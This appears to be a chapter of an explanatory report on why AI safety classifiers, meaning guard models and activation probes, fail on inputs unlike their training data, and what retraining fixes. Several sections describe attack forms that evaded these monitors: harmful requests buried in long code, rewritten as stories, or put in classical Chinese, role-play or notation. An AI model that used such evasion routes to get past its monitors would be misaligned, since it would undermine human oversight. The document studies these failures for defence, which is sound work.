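On Waterbirds, removing a group cut group DRO's worst-group accuracy by more than half and left it no better than ordinary training. CRM did best on all four datasets, though a simpler method that corrects a classifier's scores came close on Waterbirds, with 75.5%. On NICO++, which has 360 groups, CRM beat ordinary training by five points, hardly more than the uncertainty in its score.

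The method needs labels for the attributes as well as the classes, and it cannot predict every missing combination. Mahajan and colleagues prove that their guarantee extends only to groups that sums and differences like the one above can reach, and that no method can go further on the same assumptions. If Waterbirds lacked both unusual groups, no sum or difference of the remaining two would produce either. With more attributes, a small share of the combinations can be enough. Three attributes with 100 values each make a million combinations, and by their theorem, about 15,000 chosen at random would be enough to reach all of them with at least 90% probability.

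This method suits the gap in the forum's filter, whose training data lack only the Portuguese threats. The assumption would hold if being a threat and being in Portuguese contributed separately to the features that the filter uses. A filter that counts words would fail this condition, because it can't learn from English threats which Portuguese words are threatening. A model pretrained on both languages might meet it, if it represents threats in much the same way in both. Testing the model on a few labelled Portuguese threats would show whether it does.

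### Attempts that the model generates

In reinforcement learning, a language model generates its own answers, so it may find a solution that is not in its training data. Later training can then build on it.

The model has to find such a solution before it can learn from it. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

If a model's success rate on a problem is one in 1,000, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds is 1.6%. If the success rate is zero, that chance stays at zero however long training continues. When only success is rewarded and every attempt at a problem fails, the reward provides no basis for favoring one attempt over another.

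Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning does more than strengthen solutions that a model could already find. In 2025, Yue and colleagues gave language models many attempts at each problem and counted the problems solved at least once. Models trained with reinforcement learning succeeded more often on the first attempt, but with enough attempts, the original models solved more problems. Later that year, *ProRL*, a paper from Nvidia, reported the opposite. Its model, trained for much longer and on more varied tasks, solved some problems that the original model failed in every attempt.

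The two results may be compatible, because a short run on narrow tasks gives a model less chance to find anything new. The card-game experiments by Jin and colleagues fit the more cautious view, since reinforcement learning mostly restored an ability that the model had lost in fine-tuning. Moonshot's results do not settle the question. According to Maier, K3's ability to exploit software flaws rose steadily as Moonshot scaled up post-training, but the test allowed only three attempts per task. K3 might have solved many more than a third of the tasks with a thousand attempts at each.

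Self-generated answers are also less useful for classifiers than for models that write code or proofs. A program can check whether code runs, but a person or another model usually has to check a classifier's label. And a filter with two possible labels has no new answers to discover. It lacks examples of certain messages, which someone has to collect, write, or generate with a language model.

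## Why do safety classifiers fail on inputs unlike their training data?

The classifiers that protect language models from misuse have the same weakness as the forum's filter, because their labelled examples cover only some of the messages people send. Most of these classifiers are guard models or probes.

### Guard models and probes

A guard model is a separate classifier that labels the text of a prompt, or of the main model's answer, as harmful or harmless. It can block a prompt before it reaches the main model, or an answer before it reaches the user. Developers usually build one by fine-tuning a pretrained language model on labelled prompts. WildGuard, for example, is a version of Mistral-7B, a general language model with seven billion parameters. According to *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026), its training covered harmful requests, refusals, and jailbreaks, which are prompts written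 to get around a model's safety training.

Developers often reuse each other's data. The guard model in *GLiGuard* (2026) was trained on WildGuard's training set, with additional labels from GPT-4.1 for harm type and jailbreak strategy. The new labels describe prompts already in that set, so any kind of prompt missing from WildGuard's training data is missing from GLiGuard's too.

A probe is much smaller and works on the main model's internal activations. As the main model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a list of numbers for every token, and the probe turns the numbers from one layer into a score. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest one averages over the $n$ tokens of the prompt:

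$$\text{score} = b + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}_j,$$

where $\mathbf{x}_j$ is the list of activations for token $j$. If the score is above a threshold, the system can block the request or check it more closely. Training adjusts only $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$, which makes it similar to last-layer retraining. The main model has to compute the activations anyway, so a probe costs almost nothing to run.

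Developers can also combine the two types. Kramár and colleagues tested an arrangement in which the probe classified most cases and passed the 8% with the least certain scores to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model instructed to act as a classifier. The combination had a lower error than either part alone, though the error bars were wide.

### Gaps of form and gaps of content

Training data has a gap of form when it covers a kind of harm but not in a particular wording, language or length. The forum filter's training data, for example, has no threats in Portuguese. A gap of content is a kind of harm with no labelled examples at all, as blackmail would be if the filter's data contained only threats.

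Filling the two gaps requires different assumptions. A threat in Portuguese is still a threat, so the existing labels imply the right answer, provided that the model connects the two languages. But labelled threats do not show whether the forum prohibits sharing pirated books, for example. That depends on the forum's rules, which could reasonably differ between two forums with identical training data.

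*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) reports an experiment on topics missing from training data. The researchers trained a small guard model on WildGuardMix, the dataset used to train WildGuard, with and without four randomly chosen topics. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall (the share of harmful prompts that the model catches).

| Topic | F1, topic in training | F1, topic removed |
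|---|---|---|
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 |
| Disinformation | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Fraud and other illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 |

Removing a topic from the training data made almost no difference in three of four cases. The data still included related topics, such as cyberattacks, hate speech and harmful misinformation, and the model had presumably learned something about violence and fraud in pretraining. By contrast, a request for the full text of a novel has little in common with these topics and looks much like an ordinary question about books.

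The copyright test was probably small. If the researchers scored each topic on harmful prompts only, both copyright scores fit a test of 31 prompts. The model would have caught 24 of them when its training data included copyright and 14 when it didn't. The drop is large, but a few prompts either way would change it noticeably.

### What the Gemini probes had in training

The Gemini study is an especially clear example of a gap in form, because Kramár and colleagues controlled which kinds of input appeared at each stage. In the study, an attack is a prompt that asks for help with a cyberattack.

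| Kind of input | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harmless short questions about security | Yes | No | Yes |
| Harmless conversations about security | Yes | No | Yes |
| Harmless long prompts | No | No | Yes |
| Short attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attacks spread over a conversation | Yes | No | Yes |
| Long attacks | No | No | Yes |
| Attacks altered with known jailbreaks | No | No | Yes |
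| Attacks that a language model rewrote as stories | No | No | Yes |

Short attacks had fewer than 10,000 tokens, while the harmless long prompts averaged over 900,000, most of them computer code. To make the long attacks, the researchers placed a harmful request before, after or inside a similar amount of code. The training set had only 3,175 examples, and just 41 of them were attacks spread over a conversation.

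Kramár and colleagues trained the probes for 1,000 epochs and observed at most mild overfitting on the validation data. This is less surprising given that each epoch processed the whole training set in one batch, so the parameters were updated only 1,000 times. But the validation data contained only ordinary short prompts and short attacks, so the validation score did not measure how well the probes would do on long inputs.

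The averaging probe missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones. The attention probe, a more flexible design, missed 10% of short attacks and 88% of long ones.

### Why length hid the attacks

An attention probe gives each token a score and a weight, and its output is the weighted average of the scores. Suppose ten tokens reveal an attack, and each has 150 times the weight of an ordinary token. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, those ten have 60% of the total weight. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, they have 0.2%, so the harmless code around them determines the result.

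Kramár and colleagues changed how the probe combines the tokens. Their selected probe takes the weighted average within every window of ten neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest result:

$$\text{score} = \max_t \; \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j},$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the weight of token $j$ and $v_j$ its score. Harmless text elsewhere in the prompt can no longer dilute the window that contains the attack. (It can still affect the activations inside that window, since the main model takes earlier text into account.)

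The first four classifiers compared in the table are probes trained without long prompts. AlphaEvolve is a Google system that automatically searches for better programs.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Conversation attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging probe | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
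| Windowed attention probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
| Probe designed by AlphaEvolve | 4.8% | 1.7% | 32.1% | 27.6% |
| Attention probe, long prompts in training | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

The windowed probe reduced the share of missed long attacks from 88% to 3% without training on a single long prompt. The attention probe had already learned from short attacks which activations indicate an attack, but its averaging diluted that signal in long prompts. The windowed design assumes that an attack remains an attack however much harmless text surrounds it, which links the long attacks missing from the training data to the short ones in it. Pasting birds onto new backgrounds relied on the same kind of assumption.

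Taking a maximum makes false alarms more likely on long prompts, because any one of hundreds of thousands of tokens could trigger one. One of the other designs, which kept the single highest-scoring token for each of its 20 sets of weights, caught every long attack but flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. Averaging over ten tokens seems to have prevented most of these false alarms.

Training on long prompts also closed the gap, so the ordinary attention probe was capable of handling them. But it made training 22 times as expensive, because the activations for long prompts did not fit in the processors' memory. The probe trained this way missed 1.3% of long attacks, which may not be a real improvement on the windowed probe's 3.0%. The other rates in that column are all multiples of 1/231, which suggests a test of 231 long attacks, of which the attention probe missed 203 and the windowed probe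 seven. The exact rate for the probe trained on long prompts, 1.34%, is not a multiple of 1/231, so the researchers may have tested it on a different sample.

The new design did little to close some other gaps. The windowed probe missed 42% of the rewritten attacks, about the same as the attention probe. Rewriting an attack as a story changes the signal, and a better way of combining tokens cannot recover a signal that none of them contain. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalisation requires both a suitable architecture and diverse training data. Even Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was pretrained on far broader data than any probe was trained on, missed a fifth of the rewritten attacks.

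A single summary score would have hidden much of this. When the researchers set the thresholds, they weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare. The weighted test error was 3.5% for the attention probe and 2.6% for the windowed probe. From those scores alone, a reader could hardly tell that one of the probes missed nearly nine in ten long attacks.

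The validation data were also a weak guide to which version of a probe to keep. Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation loss. The version that did best on the test data was often much better than the one they kept, and they suggest that a better mix of validation data might narrow the difference.

### Holding out whole datasets

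A developer can simulate an unknown gap by leaving out an entire source of data. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) used 18 public datasets containing 105,000 prompts. The malicious prompts included harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract secrets, and indirect injections, which hide instructions in material such as emails. Fomin trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and split the data in two ways. In ordinary cross-validation, every dataset contributed prompts to both training and testing. In the stricter version, Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and tested the probes on it.

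Fomin measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random malicious prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. The AUC fell from 0.996 in cross-validation to 0.912 with whole datasets held out. It also fell for three other language models, by between 8.0 and 16.5 points.

Most of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so any trace of a prompt's source also predicted its label, just as the clinic's equipment predicted enlarged hearts in the X-rays. A simple classifier could identify a prompt's dataset from its activations 89% of the time. But Fomin does not claim that these shortcuts caused the fall, because removing 14 features that depended on particular datasets barely changed the AUC. A substantial gap also remained on datasets that contained both kinds of prompt.

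The average conceals large differences between datasets:

- Accuracy on SafeGuard, a mixed set of attacks and harmless prompts, was almost the same whether the dataset was in training (97.9%) or not (96.7%).
- With a collection of jailbreaks in several languages held out, the probe caught only 55.8% of them, which suggests a gap of form.
- The probe caught 98.9% of the indirect injections in a dataset called InjecAgent. A probe on Qwen-3.5-2B, a smaller language model, caught none of them.

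The two probes in the last example learned from the same labelled prompts, so the difference must come from the activations of the two language models or from which layer each probe used.

Fomin also tried several remedies. Weighting each example inversely to the size of its dataset lowered accuracy on held-out datasets by 1.0 percentage point, and using the square root of the size instead lowered it by 0.5. Balancing the kinds of attack lowered it by 0.8, and rebalancing the labels within each dataset changed nothing. Training the probe to ignore the source of a prompt raised accuracy by 0.4 points, but the effects on individual datasets varied widely from run to run.

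Holding out a whole family of attacks is a harsher test than holding out one dataset, because it also removes similar datasets from training. For direct harmful requests, accuracy fell from 71.1% with one dataset held out to 44.6% with the whole family held out. For jailbreaks and indirect injections, it fell by one percentage point or less. Training on the other datasets in those two families had apparently helped little, perhaps because they differed from each other almost as much as from datasets in other families.

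Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026), in *GuardNet*, compared data with extra training more directly. Their small attack detector scored an F1 of 0.46 on a held-out dataset. Adding sources with more languages and more kinds of attack raised this to 0.87 with the same architecture. The company later had to drop several sources after a licence check, and the score fell by about 0.16. Training for more epochs on the remaining data recovered only 0.023. The company's main benchmark had just 50 prompts, and the researchers call the work exploratory, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Still, such a small recovery is what one would expect if the dropped sources had covered attacks that the others did not.

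### Ten guard models and 145 new prompts

Published guard models are harder to test this way because outsiders often don't know what was in their training data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, November 2025) instead tested ten openly available guard models on 145 new prompts written for the study, along with 1,300 from public datasets. Many of the new prompts presented a harmful aim as business or research.

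Qwen3Guard-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, was the most accurate model on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy also fell the most, to 33.8% on the new prompts. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell the least, from 56.2% to 49.7%, but it was still wrong on about half of the new prompts. In 11% of its responses, it answered the prompt instead of classifying it.

With only 145 new prompts, each accuracy has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Chance could therefore explain the IBM model's fall of 6.5 points, but not Qwen3Guard's fall of 57.2 points.

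The new set also had a smaller share of harmless prompts, ten of 145 compared with about 500 of 1,300 in the public set. A guard model that rarely flags anything gets nearly all the harmless prompts right, so its accuracy falls when they make up a smaller share, even if it detects attacks just as well as before. The middle column below, estimated from Young's figures, gives the accuracy each model would have had on the new mix if it had handled harmful and harmless prompts as well as it did in the public set.

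| Guard model | Public prompts | Expected from the new mix alone | New prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 51% | 49.7% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 27% | 24.8% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 85% | 41.5% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 91% | 33.8% |

The change in the mix of inputs accounts for nearly all of LlamaGuard's 26-point drop, since LlamaGuard was about as poor at detecting the new attacks as the public ones. The drops for WildGuard and Qwen3Guard need another explanation.

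Contamination is one possible explanation. If the public prompts were in a model's training data, its 91% would partly reflect memorization, and the lower figure would be the better estimate of how it handles unfamiliar prompts. Young suspects this but says the study cannot prove it. A model might equally have learned the style of public attacks without seeing those particular prompts. In that case, the new prompts would simply take a form that its training data didn't cover.

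The labels are also debatable. One of Young's examples of a new attack is a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which any security trainee might ask. Annotators agreed closely on the labels, but their agreement does not show that a guard model ought to block such a question. Young also wrote the prompts to expose weaknesses, and acknowledges that this may have favoured styles of attack that he expected to succeed. The 57-point fall is good evidence that a model can have a high public score and still be poor at detecting professionally worded attacks, but it is not an estimate of how often the model would fail in use.

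### Uneven coverage of harms

Testing many kinds of harm separately makes it easier to find gaps in content coverage. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) takes more than 400 risk categories from over 150 policy documents, including platform rules, company codes of conduct and laws. It uses language models to generate over 100,000 harmful and harmless examples, then tests 19 guard models on them.

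On Instagram's rules, the models averaged an F1 of 71.5 for hate speech but 27.3 for misrepresenting one's identity. Individual models were even more uneven. Meta's LlamaGuard 4 scored 83.5 on cybersecurity and 6.0 on the European Union's data protection law.

Kang and colleagues attribute such differences to risks that are underrepresented in development. That is plausible, but a difference in policy could produce the same scores as a lack of examples. Meta may never have intended LlamaGuard to enforce data protection law, in which case the model is applying its developer's definition of harm correctly. Either way, a company that has to comply with that law is left with a gap of content.

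A guard model can perform much worse on attacks it wasn't trained to detect. In a comparison by Fomin, an earlier LlamaGuard caught 97.4% of direct harmful requests, which it was trained to detect, but only 28.9% of jailbreaks and 27.4% of indirect injections.

A classifier's coverage can improve between versions. Kang and colleagues found that the average F1 on Instagram's rules rose from 29.4 for the first LlamaGuard to 60.5 for the fourth, and from 4.5 to 69.2 on misinformation. The underlying language model changed as well as the training data, so broader data may not explain all of the improvement. But on hate speech, the score fell from 77.7 for the third version to 73.4 for the fourth.

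## What does retraining on a discovered failure fix?

Once developers know what a safety classifier misses, they can retrain it on examples of that failure. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a series of these updates at Sangfor, a Chinese technology company. Between April and June 2026, 15 new threats required an update to the company's guard model, and the paper covers six of them, one per round of retraining. Two of the authors work for Sangfor and the first did the research there as an intern, so they were evaluating their own product. They have released their test sets, so others can check the results.

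### How Sangfor makes a patch

Each round has six steps:

1. Sangfor's security team confirms the failure, describes it and collects at least 30 examples.
2. Three language models generate about 4,000 new examples, half of them harmful and half harmless.
3. A checking stage tests the label and format of each example and the variety of the batch, and sends faulty ones back.
4. The current guard classifies each remaining example eight times. The system keeps all the examples that the guard finds hard and some of the easy ones.
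5. Sangfor trains a new guard from the same base model, Qwen3-1.7B, on everything it has kept from this round and earlier ones.
6. The new version goes into service if its F1 score on the new threat is at least 95 and its score on each earlier threat has fallen by no more than five points. If it scores below 90 on the new threat, the system generates new data. Otherwise it runs a corrective training stage.

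Three of the six threats came from gaps in the forms of request that the training data covered: harmful requests were rewritten in classical Chinese, framed as role-play, or expressed in mathematical notation. For these threats, the language models derive rewriting rules from the examples and apply them to plain requests that Sangfor has already labelled. They rewrite both harmless and harmful requests so that the unusual form does not predict the label.

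The other three were gaps in content: false claims about which country a territory belongs to, dangerous safety advice, and help with gambling. For each gap, the language models write new messages on the topic, half of them harmless. A harmless message about gambling might discourage it. Without such messages, the guard could learn to flag every mention of betting, just as a network could learn to associate a heart clinic's equipment with enlarged hearts.

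A round takes about 16 hours, or 24 with the corrective stage, including two hours of human work. Sangfor's staff previously needed 40 to 90 hours per threat.

### Most of the improvement came with a threat's own data

The table gives each version's F1 score on all six threats, in the order in which Sangfor added their data.

| Version | Data added | Classical Chinese | Territory | Safety advice | Gambling | Role-play | Notation |
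|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 72.68 | 21.56 | 60.96 | 52.42 | 84.13 | 57.95 |
| 1 | Classical Chinese | 96.65 | 24.62 | 71.29 | 58.05 | 86.82 | 57.40 |
| 2 | Territory | 96.11 | 98.98 | 70.00 | 55.46 | 84.77 | 62.85 |
| 3 | Safety advice | 95.56 | 98.85 | 99.21 | 59.97 | 87.05 | 64.69 |
| 4 | Gambling | 95.23 | 99.36 | 99.61 | 98.61 | 87.33 | 66.61 |
| 5 | Role-play | 96.41 | 98.99 | 99.21 | 99.03 | 98.44 | 68.67 |
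| 6 | Notation | 96.24 | 99.12 | 99.22 | 98.20 | 97.87 | 97.00 |

The score on territorial claims rose by three points when Sangfor added classical-Chinese data, then by 74 when it added data on territorial claims. The gambling score stayed between 52 and 60 through three rounds and reached 98.61 in the fourth. Scores on patched threats stayed high in later rounds because each version trained again on all earlier batches.

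Training on some threats also improved the guard's scores on others. The notation score rose by almost 11 points over five rounds before training included any notation data, and the safety-advice score rose by 10 in the first round. These gains were modest, and both scores were still poor, since a guard that flagged every message would score 62 on the notation test and 82 on the safety-advice test. The safety-advice test has only 184 messages, and each version of the guard comes from a separate training run, so some of the smaller changes are probably chance.

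The tests draw heavily on messages that Sangfor's guard had misclassified, so the low starting scores are partly due to how the researchers chose the messages. This selection does not explain why scores stayed low through several rounds of retraining and then jumped.

Ming and colleagues repeated the six rounds with three other base models. Before any patches, these models scored between 88 and 90 on classical Chinese, compared with 73 for Sangfor's. On territorial claims, none of the four scored above 22, and the eight-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than Sangfor's, which has 1.7 billion. A better base model can evidently help with an unfamiliar form, perhaps because it handles classical Chinese better, but it doesn't contain information about which territorial claims a Chinese company's customers want to block.

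That also complicates the comparison with other companies' guard models, which scored between 0 and 27 on territorial claims. The developers of those models may never have intended to block such claims, so the low scores may not be the blind spots that Ming and colleagues describe.

The researchers also tested the three gaps of form on attacks made with published methods instead of Sangfor's traffic. These test sets contain only harmful messages. Precision is therefore always 100%, and if $R$ is the share of attacks the guard catches,

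$$F_1 = \frac{2R}{1+R}, \qquad R = \frac{F_1}{2 - F_1}.$$

Converting the published scores gives the following shares.

| Attack | Caught before its patch | Caught after its patch |
|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 60% | 89% |
| Role-play | 80% | 96% |
| Notation | 63% | 86% |

The patches clearly worked on attacks from outside the company, although the guard still missed one in seven notation attacks, a higher miss rate than its F1 of 92.36 suggests. These sets cannot measure false alarms, because a guard that flagged everything would get a perfect score.

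### What weighting can do once the examples exist

Sangfor's method for choosing examples is a form of subsetting. It counts an example as hard if the current guard gets it wrong at least once in eight attempts, or if the guard's average confidence is 80% or less. The method keeps every hard example. It also adds easy examples, up to half as many as the hard ones for the label the guard already handles better, and up to a quarter as many for the other label.

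Ming and colleagues compared this mixture with three alternatives.

| Examples kept | Gambling: number | Gambling: F1 | Role-play: number | Role-play: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4,000 | 97.32 | 4,000 | 98.46 |
| Hard only | 2,080 | 90.06 | 1,674 | 89.37 |
| Hard, plus easy ones in Sangfor's proportions | 2,740 | 98.61 | 2,235 | 98.44 |
| Hard, plus easy ones with the proportions swapped | 2,980 | 94.00 | 2,368 | 97.26 |

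Training on only the hard examples lowered the score by eight to nine points compared with Sangfor's mixture. The original guard missed most of the gambling messages but flagged two-thirds of the harmless role-play, so its hard examples are mostly harmful for gambling and mostly harmless for role-play. A guard trained only on them picks up that imbalance. The easy examples also train the new guard on messages the old one classified correctly.

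The number of examples does not explain all of this. With the proportions swapped, the gambling set was larger than Sangfor's own mixture, but the resulting guard flagged 8.0% of harmless messages instead of 1.5%.

Sangfor's mixture did about as well as the full set. Its 1.3-point lead on gambling amounts to nine messages out of 756. The benefit is a training set about a third smaller for gambling and 44% smaller for role-play. Careful weighting saved computing time, but the large improvement over the original guard came from including the new examples.

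The corrective stage is an even more direct test of weighting and extra training. It uses reinforcement learning for three more epochs on all the accumulated data, and penalises mistakes more heavily on examples that the guard often gets wrong. Ming and colleagues needed it in two of the six rounds. In the fifth, it had these effects:

| Threat | F1 before the stage | F1 after the stage |
|---|---|---|
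| Classical Chinese | 93.76 | 96.41 |
| Territory | 97.62 | 98.99 |
| Safety advice | 97.59 | 99.21 |
| Gambling | 97.03 | 99.03 |
| Role-play | 93.46 | 98.44 |
| Notation (no data yet) | 73.19 | 68.67 |

The corrective stage raised the score on every threat in the training data but lowered it on notation, the only threat missing from that data. Adding the role-play data had raised the notation score by almost seven points, and the corrective stage reversed more than half of that gain. In the first round, however, the same kind of stage raised the score on safety advice from 69.35 to 71.29 before Sangfor had added any data on it. Two comparisons are too few to establish a pattern, but they fit the idea that weights and extra epochs have no reliable effect on missing kinds of input.

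### Why a thousand variants are better than a thousand copies

Sangfor starts with 30 examples and generates thousands. An earlier study, *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024), tested how well a developer can defend against each of six types of jailbreak after seeing just one successful example of it. The researchers used a language model to write 1,000 variants of each example, which applied the same strategy to request other kinds of harm. They then fine-tuned a guard model, Llama Guard 2, for one epoch on these variants and an equal number of harmless prompts.

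The average attack success rate across three protected language models fell by a factor of more than 240 on new attacks of the same types, and by a factor of more than 15 on altered versions, such as attacks that used a different code to hide the request.

Peng and colleagues also varied the number of generated variants while keeping the training set the same size. With no variants, they filled the set with copies of the observed attacks, and about 12% of attacks succeeded, averaged over the same types and the altered versions. With 1,000 variants of each observed attack, about 1.3% succeeded.

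Retraining on many copies of even one observed attack helped a good deal, since the reductions above imply that very roughly 40% of attacks succeeded before any retraining. The attack was new evidence, and copying it increased its weight. The variants then reduced the remaining successes by a factor of about nine.

Variants help because they show which parts of an attack can change. Suppose the observed attack asks for stolen card numbers as part of a scene in a play. If every training attack is a copy of this message, the classifier can fit them all by reacting to the card numbers, the play or one odd word, and adding more copies doesn't favour any of these rules over the others. If the variants put other harmful requests in the same scene, a classifier that reacts only to card numbers no longer fits all the training attacks.

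The additional information comes from the language model that writes the variants, which has to identify what makes the attack work and preserve it while changing the rest. Peng and colleagues found many failures, including one in which a request for a weapon became a request for a device to warn the neighbours of an emergency. Since every variant counts as an attack in training, such failures train the guard to block harmless messages. Using a more capable language model helped somewhat. Attack success was about 40% lower with the strongest model than with the weakest, though the improvement was uneven.

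This dependence also explains why Sangfor failed on one threat in 15, an attack in a language with little training data. The language models that generate Sangfor's examples are weak in such languages, so the patching system had the same gap as the guard. After two unsuccessful rounds, it handed the problem to the security team. In that situation, a few hundred messages written by fluent speakers may be more useful than thousands of generated ones.

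### Retraining while attacks keep changing

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a test of the same method on attacks by people. The company hires outsiders to look for ways around its safeguards, and one such programme had produced about 16,000 prompts. Anthropic split them by date, generated variants of the earlier half and trained a classifier on these variants. The success rate of the later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. Both halves came from the same programme, so many of the later attacks probably used strategies from the earlier half. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and testing it took one to two hours, although deploying it could take days.

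In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) followed a detector over a longer period, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023, in date order. A detector trained only on the first month missed 0.2% of attacks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Over the whole period, it caught 95.8% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. With weekly retraining, the detector caught 99.7%. Retraining worked just as well with the detector's own labels for each week's prompts as with the true labels.

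Attacks changed slowly enough for this to work. Each week's prompts were similar to those of the week before, so the detector could label nearly all of them correctly and then learn from the small differences. Piet and colleagues also tested the detector on two families of automated attacks that were absent from the data. Of the prompts that drew a harmful response from a language model, it caught only 10% in one family and 14% in the other, despite months of weekly retraining.

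If such attacks had begun to appear in the traffic, self-labelling could have made the problem worse. The detector would have labelled most of them harmless and then trained on those labels, so attacks that had been missing from the training data would have entered it with the wrong label. Self-labelling also hurt when Piet and colleagues trained the first detector on one week of data instead of one month. The self-labelled version then caught 97.5% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%, slightly fewer than a detector they never retrained.

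They also tried to save computing time by retraining only on the half of the data the detector was least certain about. The share of attacks caught fell from 99.8% to 97.8%, again slightly below the share caught without retraining. Like Sangfor's test with only hard examples, this suggests that retraining needs ordinary examples as well as hard ones.

*Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (October 2025) helps explain why patches transfer unevenly. The study held out one type of jailbreak at a time from a classifier's training data. The more a type's strategy differed from the others, the less likely the classifier was to detect it.

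### Patches can cause false alarms

In Anthropic's test, the new classifier also blocked more harmless questions. On a set of graduate-level biology questions, false alarms rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic attributes the increase to more blocking of biology in general and expects that generating harmless examples of advanced biology would reduce false alarms. Sangfor builds the same remedy into each round.

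In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five commercial and open guard models on harmless prompts containing words common in attacks, such as "override". Two of the guards flagged 54% and 59% of these prompts, compared with 14% and 9% of ordinary harmless ones. The researchers attribute this to a lack of harmless training examples that resemble attacks.

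The words explain only part of the difference. When the researchers removed them from the same 113 prompts, the first guard's false alarms fell by 30 points, but the second's by only 11. Something else about the prompts must have caused most of the second guard's false alarms.

Adding harmless examples does not always solve the problem either. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) tested SecAlign, which trains language models to ignore instructions hidden in the material they read. Its training data included harmless security documents. Models trained this way rarely refused ordinary text with attack-like words, but they refused between 45% and 65% of harmless security texts with such words. The researchers conclude that the models had learned to react to the combination of a security topic and attack-like words. The test included only 61 harmless texts, so the rates are uncertain. This resembles Alavi's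 experiments, where removing one shortcut exposed another.

Some recent guards avoid most of these false alarms. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that, on a similar set of harmless prompts, Qwen3Guard flagged at most 3.5% and Llama Guard 4 at most 2.7%, while Granite flagged 10.6% of prompts with three suspicious words. The study's own model and ShieldGemma flagged none. But ShieldGemma may flag very little overall, since two versions of it scored 0.00 and 0.10 on territorial claims in Sangfor's tests.

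Developers can also accept false alarms deliberately. In a post on its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic describes a "safety margin" of harmless and low-risk requests that its cybersecurity classifiers block as a precaution. Widening the margin moves the classifier's threshold but gives it no new information about attacks. Anthropic (2026) said that a new classifier it introduced for the model in July 2026 flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. A spokesperson had told Fortune (2026) in June that users might see more false alarms as the company refined its classifiers in response to new threats.

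Even a low rate matters in a service with many users. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that an earlier Anthropic system refused 0.38% of live traffic and increased computing costs by 23%, which together limited its practical use. Ming and colleagues give no comparable figure for Sangfor. The 1.5% false-alarm rate in the gambling test comes from messages selected to be difficult, so it is a poor guide to the rate among ordinary customers.

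### Patches can weaken older defences

Retraining a classifier on a new threat can also make it worse at detecting older ones. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) warns that updating a guard's existing parameters carries this risk, and proposes separate guards for different threats. Sangfor avoids much of this problem by starting from the base model each time and including every earlier batch in training. The training set therefore grows with each threat, which is one reason to discard easy examples.

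Some scores still changed between rounds. On a general set of moderation examples from OpenAI, the guard's F1 fell from 77.75 to 73.76 in the gambling round and recovered to 76.95 in the next. The guard caught between 85% and 95% of the published classical-Chinese attacks in versions 2 to 6, although none of those rounds targeted classical Chinese. Neither change would have blocked a release under Sangfor's rule, because the rule covers only threats the company has already patched and allows each score to fall by up to five points. Successive falls could add up, though they did not in these six rounds.

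### Failures nobody has noticed

All these methods start with a known failure. Sangfor counts its 16 hours from when the security team starts to confirm a threat, which leaves out the days or weeks the threat may have gone unnoticed. According to Ming and colleagues, customer reports reveal most content gaps. For example, a bank noticed that the guard was letting gambling requests through.

To find gaps that no customer has reported, Sangfor gives each message a novelty score. A language model turns the message $x$ into a list of numbers $\phi(x)$ that represents its meaning, and the system finds the ten training messages with the most similar lists. The score is the average distance to them:

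$$s(x) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{x' \in N(x)} \big(1 - \cos(\phi(x), \phi(x'))\big),$$

where $N(x)$ is the set of those ten messages and the cosine is 1 for lists that point in the same direction. If the average similarity is 0.9, the score is 0.1. If it is 0.4, the score is 0.6.

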